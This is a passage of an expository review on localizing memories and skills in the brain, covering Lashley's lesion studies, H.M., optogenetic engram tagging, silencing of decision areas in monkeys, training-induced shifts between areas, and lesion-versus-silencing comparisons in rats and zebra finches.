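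### Does the location of a lesion matter?

A rat can learn a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If a lesion removes one of these, the rat can use the others, so lesions in different places will do similar amounts of harm even though each area has a different function. In reply to a version of this objection, Lashley and Wiley said that depriving a rat of a sense slows its maze learning much less than destroying the corresponding part of the cortex does. The visual cortex must therefore contribute something besides sight, but it need not contribute the same thing as the cortex for touch, because two different losses can cause the same number of errors.

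It is also unclear whether damage to different areas caused equal losses. Lashley and Wiley picked out 51 rats whose lesions lay mostly in one area and averaged about 16% of the cortex. On the final maze, rats with damage to the motor, touch or visual area made 154, 173 and 157 errors on average, respectively, and those with damage to the auditory area made 92. Individual rats varied so much that, judging from the reported spread, the true average for motor lesions could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 270 errors. Lashley and Wiley called their data "inconclusive" on whether all areas are exactly equivalent. They also listed 14 rats that had large lesions and did far better than expected, and could match almost every one with a rat that had a practically identical lesion and a poor record.

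The lesions were crude as well. In 1926 Lashley left their extent and shape "largely to chance" and could measure their extent to within about five percentage points. Nearly all of them went through the cortex into the white matter beneath, cutting fibres that connect other areas. Large lesions also tended to damage the hippocampus, a structure folded beneath the cortex. Lashley thought this was probably irrelevant, but he based that judgement only on the anatomy of the hippocampus. Lashley and Wiley later found that, for mazes, leaving out every rat with more than slight damage below the cortex hardly changed the correlations.

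More careful placement of lesions did reveal an effect of location. In 1970 Roger Thomas reanalysed Lashley's 1929 records of how well rats remembered the maze with eight dead ends. He suggested that an area in the parietal cortex, towards the top of the brain, mattered more than others. Thomas and Weir (1975) tested this with 22 rats in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*. They trained the rats on the same maze, confirmed ten days later that they remembered it, operated, and tested them again after another ten days. Six rats lost a small piece of parietal cortex, six lost cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, five lost the tip of the frontal lobes, and five had only the preliminary surgery.

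Both the parietal and the inner frontal lesions significantly increased errors. Removing the frontal tip did not, although the frontal-tip and parietal lesions were about the same size, at 5% to 10% of the cortex. The groups were small, and the losses were mild compared with those Lashley had found after lesions of more than 15%. Thomas and Weir's results give good reason to think that location matters, but they do not contradict the finding that bigger lesions do more harm.

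Lashley himself found an exception in vision. His later work identified areas critical for seeing patterns. Damage there could have an all-or-nothing effect on this ability, and the amount of tissue lost did not predict how badly a rat performed.

Mass action has held up better than equipotentiality. Lashley repeated the visual experiment with new rats and again found that memory loss grew with the size of the lesion. He could also cut the visual region along almost any line without abolishing the habit, which rules out a single chain of connections across it. The claim that every part of the cortex is equivalent for mazes has not held up, and Lashley never applied it to simple visual habits.

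### The patient H.M.

Lashley had searched almost entirely in the cortex. In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who had incapacitating epilepsy. Scoville removed large sections of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue in the medial (inner) temporal lobe. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) recount in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* that H.M. could not form new memories of events for the rest of his life, and could not recall events from some years before the surgery. His older memories were largely intact, and he could still learn new motor skills.

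The damage to H.M.'s brain had a clear, lasting and specific effect. Rats without a visual cortex learned to choose the lit compartment at the normal speed, but no other part of H.M.'s brain took over forming new memories in the decades that followed. He had not suffered a general loss of intelligence or of the ability to learn, which would have affected his learning of motor skills too. One patient cannot show that the two kinds of learning rely on separate parts of the brain, because that would also require a patient with the opposite pattern of loss.

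H.M.'s surgery located a process, the making of new memories. The hippocampus and neighbouring tissue were necessary for it, and perhaps for keeping or retrieving recent memories for a few years. H.M. still remembered his childhood after surgeons removed this tissue, so those older memories must have been stored elsewhere, or at least elsewhere as well.

Miry, Li and Chen (2021), in *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, compare the two main accounts of the hippocampus's role in memory. In the *memory index theory*, hippocampal cells work like entries in an index. They reactivate the groups of cortical cells that hold the content of an experience, but hold none of it themselves. In the *cognitive map theory*, the hippocampus also supplies part of the content, the location of the event. Losing the index would prevent recall without destroying the content stored in the cortex, so a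 patient's failure to recall something is weak evidence that the memory was in the missing tissue.

### Tagging the cells of one memory

Lashley could remove only whole patches of tissue. If a region has 100,000 cells and 5,000 of them, evenly scattered, carry a habit, destroying any fifth of the region removes about 1,000 of those 5,000. The damage to the habit will then grow with the size of the lesion and hardly depend on its position. Mass action and equipotentiality predict the same pattern, even though 95% of the cells in this example have nothing to do with the habit. Lashley's results within the visual region are therefore compatible with a habit being stored in specific cells.

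To find such cells, researchers have to mark the ones that were active while an animal was learning. Ramirez and colleagues do this in mice using a gene called *c-fos*, which switches on in neurons that have recently been active. In specially bred mice, the same signal also makes a protein that can switch on a second gene, which the researchers deliver with a virus. The second gene makes a channel that causes the neuron to fire under blue light. Doxycycline, a drug given in the mice's food, stops the protein from switching on the second gene. Taking the mice off the drug for one training session therefore tags only the neurons active in that session, and putting them back on it prevents further tagging.

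In their main experiment, the researchers targeted the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps to tell similar places apart. Mice still on the drug explored a first box and showed little fear. The researchers then took them off the drug and gave them foot shocks in a second box. The next day, they returned the mice to the first box, back on the drug. When the researchers switched on the light, the mice froze, a sign of fear, although they had never been shocked in that box.

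Three comparisons narrow down what caused the freezing. Mice that had visited the second box without shocks did not freeze under the light, although the visit had activated about as many cells, roughly 6% of the dentate gyrus. Mice with the same training but without the light-sensitive channel did not freeze either. In a third group, the researchers tagged the cells active in the harmless first box, then gave the shocks in the second box with tagging blocked. These mice had a fear memory, but the light activated cells tagged before that memory formed, and it did not increase their freezing. Activating an arbitrary 6% of the dentate gyrus is therefore not enough to frighten a mouse.

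Other teams have tested whether the tagged cells are necessary for recall. Miry and colleagues report that killing the tagged cells of a fear memory in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, abolished freezing. Silencing tagged cells in the hippocampus only partly impaired recall, but the test was incomplete because the silencing reached only some of those cells. Activating only some of them, however, was enough to produce the full response. Miry and colleagues attribute this difference to *pattern completion*, in which part of a stored pattern activates the rest. If they are right, activating a few cells leads researchers to overestimate how much those cells matter on their own, and silencing a few leads them to underestimate it.

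### What reactivation leaves open

The light experiment shows that activating the tagged cells is enough to cause freezing, but these cells may only trigger the parts of the brain that store the memory, as an index would. In support of this reading, when one team silenced tagged cells in another part of the hippocampus during recall, the matching groups of cells in the cortex did not reactivate properly.

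Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, have broader doubts. They would drop the word "engram" and speak of a group of neurons supporting a memory. In their view, the light does not reproduce natural recall. It makes all the tagged cells fire at once, whereas natural recall activates a much smaller share of them, and cells that respond to places normally fire one after another as an animal moves. Freezing is also a behaviour, so an animal that freezes may be reliving the shock, afraid without remembering anything, or merely unable to move.

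The third comparison above addresses part of this. If the light simply immobilized mice, it should have done so whichever box's cells it activated. It is harder to tell whether the mouse remembers the event, because the researchers can observe only what it does.

Hardt and Sossin also question whether whole neurons are the right unit. A memory might depend on certain synapses, the connections between neurons, so calling a neuron an "engram cell" assumes an answer that nobody has established. Evidence that Miry and colleagues review supports this concern. Neurons that happen to be more excitable just before an experience are more likely to join the group that encodes it, and two experiences a few hours apart often recruit many of the same cells. Yet researchers have erased one memory and left a similar one intact even though the two shared cells, so something smaller than the cell must keep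 them separate. The tag records only that a cell was active, while what the animal learned may lie in particular connections, a difference like that between activations and weights in a language model.

### Whether the cells stay the same

The cells that take part in a memory can change gradually without any damage or retraining, which is often called *drift*. Hardt and Sossin cite a study that tracked the hippocampal cells involved in a spatial memory for 30 days and found an overlap of only about 15%. This is evidence against a memory having a fixed set of cells, since the same ones should then be active whenever the animal remembers. The small spines on which many synapses sit also last only one to two weeks in the hippocampus.

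An overlap of 15% can be above or below chance, depending on how many cells are active at a time. Two unrelated groups that each make up 6% of a region would share about 6% of their members by chance, so 15% would be well above chance. In a region where a fifth of the cells are active each time, it would be below chance. Drift also does not seem to affect all cells equally. According to Miry and colleagues, tagged hippocampal cells that respond to places are less likely than untagged ones to change their preferred location in a new environment. This finding concerns changes between places, not over weeks, but it suggests that a tagged minority is more stable than the cells around it.

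Hardt and Sossin see two possible explanations for the turnover. The hippocampus may normally lose its memories within weeks, in which case any lasting memories must depend on other parts of the brain, or it may keep them by regularly reassigning them to different cells. Reassignment would resemble migration in a healthy brain, but recordings of activity cannot establish that it happens. The original cells might still be necessary after becoming less active, and the newly active cells might contribute nothing, as in the cocaine experiment described earlier. To find out, researchers have to silence the old and new cells separately, weeks after the learning, and test whether the memory survives in each case.

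## Decision neurons in monkeys and what happens when they are silenced

Some of the best-known neural correlates of behaviour come from monkeys trained to make simple visual decisions. Single neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the cortex fire faster as evidence for a choice builds up, and their firing predicts what the monkey will choose. *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes how this area became a model for studying decision-making over two decades. Silencing it has given conflicting results, and in some experiments the effect wore off while the neurons were still silent.

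### The random-dot task

In the usual task, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots and judges their overall direction. The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the fraction of dots that move together, while the rest move at random (Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen, 2003). The monkey answers with a rapid eye movement, called a *saccade*, to one of two targets, for example the left one for leftward motion. If few dots move together, a brief glimpse is unreliable, and the monkey does better by accumulating evidence over time.

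Each neuron in the middle temporal area (MT) responds to motion in a preferred direction within its own part of the visual field. In the leading model of the task, the brain subtracts the activity of neurons that prefer one direction from the activity of those that prefer the other, and keeps a running total. Suppose the rightward group fires 52, 49 and 55 times in three successive moments, and the leftward group 48, 50 and 47 times. The differences are 4, −1 and 8, so the total goes from 4 to 3 to 11, and the monkey answers "right" once the total is high enough.

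The firing of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) resembles this running total. Each neuron responds to a particular location. If one of the targets is there, the neuron's firing rises while the evidence favours that target, and rises faster when the motion is stronger. Shadlen and Gold (2004), in *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, argued that decisions form through activity that outlasts the stimulus, accumulates evidence for one option over another, and is related to the movement the animal intends to make. When other researchers electrically stimulated LIP neurons, monkeys chose the corresponding target slightly more often.

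But a neuron that only prepared the eyes to move would also predict the choice, even if the decision was made elsewhere. It would resemble unit D in the three-unit system described earlier, which copied the output but had no effect on it. Stimulating LIP doesn't show that the decision is made there either, because the current can also activate areas connected to LIP.

### Silencing the better predictor

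Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from neurons in areas MT and LIP and then silenced each area in turn. They measured how well each neuron predicted choices using its *choice probability*. For two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, this is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in the choice it favours. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing does not predict the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

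To silence the neurons, Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby cells from firing but spares nerve fibres passing through. They confirmed with electrodes that the cells had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Their performance recovered when the dots moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells did not cover, so drowsiness from the drug did not explain the deficit.

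Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by only 3.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Judging from the reported statistics, the true loss could be up to about 9%, still far less than the loss from silencing MT. The monkeys did not favour either target, and they weighted early and late motion as they had before.

The drug did affect a different task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often. (Each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite side of the visual field.) LIP therefore seemed to contribute to choosing between locations but not to judging motion.

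It makes sense that the area with the weaker correlates mattered more. A single MT neuron supplies a tiny share of the evidence, so its own fluctuations will rarely change the choice, even if the monkey needs MT as a whole. A neuron that receives a finished decision will predict it well without contributing to it.

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, had found the same in rats that listened to clicks from two speakers and reported which side had produced more. Neurons in the rats' parietal cortex and in a frontal area both track the accumulating evidence. Silencing the frontal area on both sides of the brain with muscimol lowered performance by 10.3%. Muscimol in the parietal cortex had little effect on these decisions, even at twice the dose, though it strongly affected trials on which either answer earned a reward.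 The activity of the frontal neurons suggested that they help accumulate the evidence, but the impairment best fitted a fault in passing on the evidence after it had been accumulated.

Katz and colleagues checked whether other areas had compensated for the silenced LIP. They found no improvement within sessions or from one session to the next. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, to reduce any help from the LIP in the other hemisphere, and the monkeys still performed normally. But muscimol takes effect slowly, so another area could have taken over before the test began.

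### A bias that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. They first mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans a saccade. These covered a stretch of cortex 6 to 10 mm long and 3 to 7 mm deep, whereas Katz and colleagues estimated that their drug had reached a sphere about 5 mm across. In one half of the brain, Jeurissen and colleagues then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as earlier studies had.

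The experiments used four monkeys, two tasks and two methods of silencing. Monkeys 1 and 2 judged the direction of moving dots. Monkeys 3 and 4 saw two targets appear in quick succession, one on each side, and had to look at where the first had appeared. Monkeys 1 to 3 received muscimol. In monkey 4, a virus had delivered the gene for an engineered receptor to LIP neurons, and the drug clozapine, injected under the skin, activated the receptor and silenced the neurons.

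In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced neurons less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by the 500th. This fading was highly reliable in three monkeys and borderline in monkey 2. The analysis included only sessions that began with a statistically significant bias, so it probably exaggerates the fading somewhat, but this selection is unlikely to explain why so large a bias almost disappeared.

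The initial bias also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys given muscimol. Jeurissen and colleagues did not detect this in monkey 4, but they had varied its clozapine dose between sessions, and the dose strongly affected the bias. The animals rested for at least three days after each silencing, so whatever reduced the bias in the muscimol monkeys must have lasted for days. By contrast, the mice studied by Quintana and colleagues were impaired again as soon as brief silencing resumed.

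Electrodes showed that the tissue stayed silent throughout each session, so the neurons had not recovered. At the end of sessions, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth. Both still strongly preferred the piece on the same side as the silenced LIP, although their bias in the visual task had faded.

This contrast suggests a possible explanation for the fading. A biased monkey loses juice in the visual task, but gets a piece of fruit whichever side it picks. It may have learned to correct for its bias in the task where the bias lost it juice, which would be closer to a change of strategy than to another area taking over LIP's function. Jeurissen and colleagues did not test this.

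The experiment also leaves LIP's contribution unclear. Silencing it consistently made the monkeys prefer one side, which Katz and colleagues had also seen when their monkeys were free to choose. The effect on sensitivity to the evidence differed between animals, though sensitivity might be expected to fall in all of them if LIP accumulates evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options, so silencing LIP in one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias.

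They also think that the fading, together with the smaller volume silenced, explains why earlier studies found no effect. One session offers weak support, because monkey 1 showed no measurable bias after receiving only 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20. But this was its fourth session, and its bias was shrinking anyway. They also suggest that the highly visible moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display gave monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence. However, Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the usual moving dots.

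Jeurissen and colleagues note that an impairment after silencing may only be a form of diaschisis, as earlier work in rats and songbirds had shown. They conclude from their own finding that the absence of an impairment does not rule out a causal role, because "causation does not imply necessity".

The researchers did not identify what compensated for LIP. They list as candidates the part of LIP the drug did not reach, LIP in the other hemisphere, and frontal areas whose neurons respond similarly. Without an identified substitute, the experiment isn't evidence of migration.

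### Compensation within a third of a second

In MT, an effect on behaviour can fade even faster. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, gave neurons in two monkeys a light-sensitive protein that reduces firing under red light. They aimed the light at small clusters of neurons that responded most strongly to the same direction of motion, and switched it on during a random half of trials. The monkeys could sometimes take a small guaranteed reward instead of answering, which showed how confident they were.

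Early in a session, the light made monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction less often. The bias was about the same as if an extra 3.5% of the dots had moved the other way. Later in the session, the bias was only 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero, although the light was by then suppressing the neurons more strongly. The effect on confidence also disappeared.

The bias also depended on the length of the trial. Early in the session, it was 4.7% when the dots were on screen for less than about 350 milliseconds, but only 0.6% on longer trials. Long and short trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not have known at the start which kind they were facing, and the suppression at the start was equally strong on both. Something must have offset the suppression during the trial, much as backup components in a language model can act within a single run. The evidence for this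 fast compensation is stronger for confidence than for choices, where the difference between long and short trials was only marginally significant.

The monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light than on trials without it, so lost rewards are unlikely to have taught them to compensate. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas treat suddenly quiet neurons as unreliable and turn to other sources, either elsewhere in MT or in other visual areas.

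Katz and colleagues had silenced a much larger part of MT, and their monkeys remained badly impaired even though the motion lasted about a second. The difference fits the idea that neighbouring neurons in MT compensate for the silenced ones, because the larger injection would have silenced those neighbours too. If so, rapid recovery after the loss of one cluster does not show that MT as a whole is replaceable.

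### Removing two areas at once

Researchers can test whether one brain area can substitute for another by removing both. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both help monkeys direct their eyes. Around 1980, Peter Schiller and colleagues removed these areas separately and together. Monkeys that lost only one largely recovered, but those that lost both had a severe and lasting deficit in eye movements.

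Units A and C in the three-unit system followed the same pattern. The lasting deficit after the double lesion also shows that the rest of the brain could not fully compensate.

Two structures that can compensate for each other's loss may still do different jobs in an intact brain. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced the superior colliculus while recording from LIP. LIP activity built up more gradually, and its average firing rate just before the monkey decided rose by more than a quarter. This suggests that the colliculus helps end a decision once enough evidence has accumulated.

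Nobody has yet used silencing to identify the area that takes over from LIP. An experimenter could wait until the bias fades, then silence each candidate area in turn and see whether the bias returns.

### Training that changes which area matters

The clearest evidence of migration comes from training rather than from damage. In *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT* (2008), Chowdhury and DeAngelis trained monkeys on two tasks that involved judging depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008) describes both tasks. In the coarse task, the monkey looked at a point and judged whether a flat surface hidden in a cloud of dots was nearer or farther than that point. In the fine task, there was no cloud, and the monkey judged whether a disc was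 slightly in front of or behind the ring around it.

Monkeys trained only on the coarse task did very badly at it when the experimenters silenced MT. After the monkeys also learned the fine task, silencing MT impaired neither task, although the coarse task had not changed. MT neurons still responded to depth as they had before, so an experimenter who only recorded from MT would have had no reason to think its role had changed.

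Chowdhury and DeAngelis concluded that the areas that make the judgement had switched to a better source of information. MT signals are of little use for the fine task, so the monkeys had to rely on another area, which could then support the coarse task too. Wallisch and Movshon name two candidates in the ventral (lower) part of the visual system. The experiment tested neither, so it shows that the monkeys stopped relying on MT but not which area they used instead.

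Chang, Mevorach and colleagues (2014), in *Training Transfers the Limits on Perception from Parietal to Ventral Cortex*, found a similar shift in people and identified both the region where it started and the region where it ended. They used magnetic pulses through the skull to disrupt the cortex briefly while volunteers did versions of the two depth tasks. They compared the effects with those of pulses to a control site at the top of the head, and adjusted the difficulty to keep volunteers at about 82% correct.

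Before training, disrupting the left parietal cortex made volunteers worse at finding a surface among noise, but disrupting the lateral occipital area, part of the ventral visual system, did not. After the volunteers had practised the fine task for three days, disrupting the lateral occipital area made them worse at finding the surface, and disrupting the parietal cortex had no effect.

Three days of rest did not produce the shift, and practising the noisy task did not make the lateral occipital area important for it. Chang and colleagues still found the shift in every volunteer they could retest one to six months later. The groups were small, with 12 people for each main comparison, but the results together are hard to explain as a general effect of practice or of the pulses.

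Training may have changed the relative importance of the two areas without giving either a new ability. The lateral occipital area already mattered for the fine task before training. Chang and colleagues think that both areas take part in both tasks, and that the noisiest stage limits how accurate a judgement can be. On this account, the parietal cortex was the limiting stage before practice, and the lateral occipital area was the limiting stage afterwards. That still counts as migration, but it does not show that a stored ability was copied from one area to the other.

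Correlations would have been a poor guide to these roles. In *fMRI Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex Relates to the Perceptual Use*, Patten and Welchman (2015) used brain scans to read depth from activity in many visual areas. The readings from the posterior parietal cortex were related to people's judgements on both tasks. Yet disrupting that region in Chang and colleagues' volunteers did not affect performance on the fine task, even before training.

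A similar shift occurs in motion perception. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes experiments in which disrupting the human counterpart of MT initially impaired people's judgements of noisy motion, while disrupting V3A, another visual area, impaired their judgements of noiseless motion. After people practised on noiseless motion, disrupting V3A impaired both kinds of judgement, and disrupting the MT counterpart impaired neither.

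Training can also make an area necessary. Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, found that silencing MT had little effect on monkeys trained to judge moving stripes. After the monkeys had trained on moving dots, silencing MT impaired their judgements of both dots and stripes. So even MT's role in seeing motion, long the textbook example of a localized function, depends partly on what the animal has practised. Wallisch and Movshon had similarly suggested that Chowdhury and DeAngelis's monkeys might have relied on MT to judge depth only because they had also trained on motion.

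### Signals that remain after silencing

Neurons whose activity predicts a choice may help cause it, receive signals about it from elsewhere, or respond to something else that also influences it, such as a recent reward. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) distinguished between some of these possibilities by measuring choice-related signals before and after silencing the same tissue.

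Hou and colleagues recorded from MT in two monkeys judging motion and from V4, another visual area, in two judging shapes. The electrodes picked up both the firing of neurons and the *local field potential*, a fluctuating voltage that partly reflects the input arriving at a site. This voltage weakens but persists when muscimol stops the local neurons from firing. The researchers split it into frequency bands and calculated a choice probability for each, comparing trials on which the monkeys performed equally well before and after the injection.

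| Frequency band | Choice probability before silencing | Choice probability after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The low-gamma signal predicted choices almost as well after silencing as before. The neurons at that site were no longer firing, so they could not have been passing the signal on to the rest of the brain, and it must have reflected input from elsewhere. A third, slower signal (5 to 30 Hz) partly reflected the outcome of the previous trial, which could influence both the voltage and the next choice. All these choice probabilities are close to 0.5, so none of the signals would predict a single choice well, but the low-gamma result held in both areas.

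In the original recordings, the low-gamma signal predicted choices slightly better than the high-gamma signal and appeared in the same fraction of a second. Nothing in those recordings indicated that it was the less important of the two.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the high-gamma signal, which did vanish, reflects activity that contributes to the choice. Silencing MT and V4 made the monkeys worse at their tasks, so neurons firing in these areas do contribute. But muscimol would also abolish a signal produced when a decision made elsewhere causes the local neurons to fire. That the signal vanished therefore shows that it depends on local firing, but not that the firing that produces it influences the choice.

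## Temporary silencing and permanent lesions in songbirds and rats

Silencing the monkeys' decision neurons had surprisingly small or brief effects, but silencing can also have misleadingly large ones. An animal may lose a skill as soon as researchers silence a region, even though the region does not store the skill and the animal can manage without that region. The best evidence comes from rats that learned to time lever presses and from zebra finches, songbirds whose males learn a courtship song when young. In each species, researchers compared briefly silencing a region with permanently destroying it, and the silencing did more harm.

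### A skill that survives the loss of motor cortex

*A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than a century of evidence linking the motor cortex to movement. Weak electric currents applied there make muscles contract, and the firing of its neurons correlates with the force, direction and speed of movements. On the localizationist assumption, learned movements should be stored there too.

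Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, trained rats to press a lever, wait 700 milliseconds and press it again for water. The range of intervals that earned the reward was wide at first and then narrowed. Learning took 10,000 to 15,000 trials, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), and each rat settled on its own routine to fill the gap, such as scratching the wall. The routines helped the experimenters tell whether a rat had found a new way to earn the water after surgery, because it would then have moved differently.

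The experimenters then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain and gave the rats several days without practice. On their first day back, the rats performed the skill with the same movements as before. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, reports in *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (2015) that the lesions significantly affected only one of 11 rats.

Another 11 rats lost their motor cortex before training. They pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing stayed erratic through months of practice and they never mastered the task, unlike 15 rats with intact brains. Lashley had found the reverse for a visual habit, which his rats needed the visual cortex to remember but not to learn.

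Practice may have moved the skill out of the motor cortex, which would count as migration, or the motor cortex may never have held the skill and only guided the circuits that did. Kawai and colleagues prefer the second explanation and describe the motor cortex as "tutoring" circuits below the cortex. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) identified part of those circuits. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, receives input from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Silencing the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum prevented rats from learning this kind of skill but had no effect on rats that had already learned it. Silencing the thalamus neurons that project there made trained rats return to the ordinary way rats press levers, and they could not relearn the task.

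### Silencing the same region for a short time

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected only 100 nanolitres of muscimol into the forelimb area of the motor cortex, on one side of the brain, in five trained rats. In earlier studies, ten times that volume had affected 4 to 14 cubic millimetres of tissue, whereas the lesions in Kawai and colleagues' rats exceeded 23 cubic millimetres. The tests lasted ten minutes, so that the rats had little chance to adapt.

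The silenced rats did much worse than rats that had lost far more tissue. The share of trials with an interval within 20% of the target (560 to 840 milliseconds) dropped sharply, and their paws no longer followed their usual paths. Two rats that later received 200 and 400 nanolitres made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

One rat showed the same contrast. It received the weakest solution of the drug, a twenty-fifth of the usual concentration, and was still impaired. Otchy and colleagues later destroyed its motor cortex, and ten days after the operation it pressed the lever just as it had before. It had not practised in the meantime, so it could not have relearned the skill.

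Adding activity had a similar effect. In five other rats, the researchers used light to make motor cortex neurons fire, at a strength that produced no visible movement while the animals rested. A 50-millisecond pulse at the first press was enough to disrupt the rest of the sequence.

The rats may have failed because the abrupt change disturbed other circuits that produce the skill. Or the motor cortex may normally control the skill, with a backup elsewhere that needs a few days to take over. Otchy and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right by recording in rats, because nobody had yet mapped the circuits responsible, so they turned to a better understood system.

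### How a finch loses its song and gets it back

A finch's song depends on an area called HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. The nucleus interface, or Nif, is one of the areas that send HVC excitatory input. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

Five other birds received muscimol in Nif. They usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. The same dose placed just above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact, so leakage into HVC does not explain the change.

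The lesioned birds had not sung on the first day, so they might have gone through the same disruption without it being heard. To test this, the researchers implanted electrodes in 11 birds and recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In four birds, the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. Background firing in HVC dropped steeply at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, meaning that it regained about 63% of the loss in that time. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, their song was reliably back to normal. By the third, HVC activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

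The change in HVC's activity seems to have come from the loss of Nif's input rather than from the current shocking HVC directly. Across all the birds, the more of Nif the current destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed. The damage had correlations of about −0.9 with two measures of how well that activity was preserved.

Otchy and colleagues used a computer model to show how HVC could recover. The model is a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons, in which each group makes the next one fire. A neuron rests at −60 millivolts and fires at −50. Most of its input comes from the previous group, but with the model's settings, Nif adds about one millivolt on average. Without input from Nif, many neurons fall just short of firing, so activity travels along the chain more slowly and often stops before the end. Neurons that fire less than usual then gradually lower their firing threshold, and a drop of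 a fraction of a millivolt is enough for activity to reach the end again. The order of the chain doesn't change, so the song returns without the bird relearning it.

This kind of self-adjustment is called *homeostatic regulation*. The model predicts that songs will slow down and break off early after the lesion, as the birds' songs did before returning to normal. However, the model recovers equally well if its neurons strengthen their synapses or become more responsive to input instead of lowering their threshold. The model therefore shows that homeostatic regulation could explain the recovery, but not which adjustment the birds' neurons made.

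### Permissive and instructive roles

Clinicians had long described diaschisis, the loss of function in an intact region connected to a damaged one, without understanding its mechanism well. Otchy and colleagues saw it begin and end in the finches. HVC was undamaged, but it stopped working properly when it lost its usual input. Similarly, an ablation can push the later layers of a language model outside their normal range.

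They regard Nif as permissive for adult song because it keeps HVC working but supplies no essential information. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the system producing the behaviour cannot otherwise get. The same region can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. Earlier work suggests that Nif is instructive when a young bird learns to imitate its tutor. Likewise, the motor cortex seems permissive for performing the lever skill and instructive for learning it.

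Quintana and colleagues designed the mouse experiment described earlier, with its three stages of brief, prolonged and again brief silencing, to tell the two roles apart. Because the impairment returned in the third stage, they classed the visual cortex as instructive for detecting faint patterns. It would not quite meet Otchy and colleagues' definition, because the mice could get the information elsewhere once they had adapted. Quintana and colleagues use "instructive" for the route an animal relies on by default, even if another route can replace it. This difference matters for locating a behaviour, because the default route may be one of several places that can support it.

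The three-stage test also depends on how quickly other areas adjust. The mice had their visual cortex silenced for about an hour a day. In that time, a finch's HVC would regain only about a quarter of its lost background firing, and it might lose that gain overnight. Disrupting a permissive region like Nif could then impair performance in all three stages, and the test would not reveal the region's role. The mice did recover in the second stage, so this problem limits the method's use elsewhere but is no reason to reject the mouse result.

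Permanent lesions also have problems. After Quintana and colleagues removed the visual cortex from other mice, many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus died, so any lasting impairment might be due to damage to the thalamus. They also cite a study in which mice trained to distinguish tones recovered this ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not during equally long silencing with light. The brain may therefore compensate for destroyed tissue in a way that it does not for silenced tissue.

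Brief silencing shows whether a behaviour depends on a region's activity at that moment, while a lesion shows whether the rest of the brain can produce the behaviour without the region after having time to adjust. In Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that the two methods disagree, because the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of what it is doing.

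### Movements that do need the motor cortex

One objection to lesion studies is that recovered animals may be doing the task in a different way. Lopes and colleagues describe monkeys that could no longer pinch food between finger and thumb after researchers cut the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord. The monkeys still got the food by clasping it more crudely, so counting the food retrieved would not have revealed the loss. This objection has little force against Kawai and colleagues' result, because their rats kept the same idiosyncratic movements.

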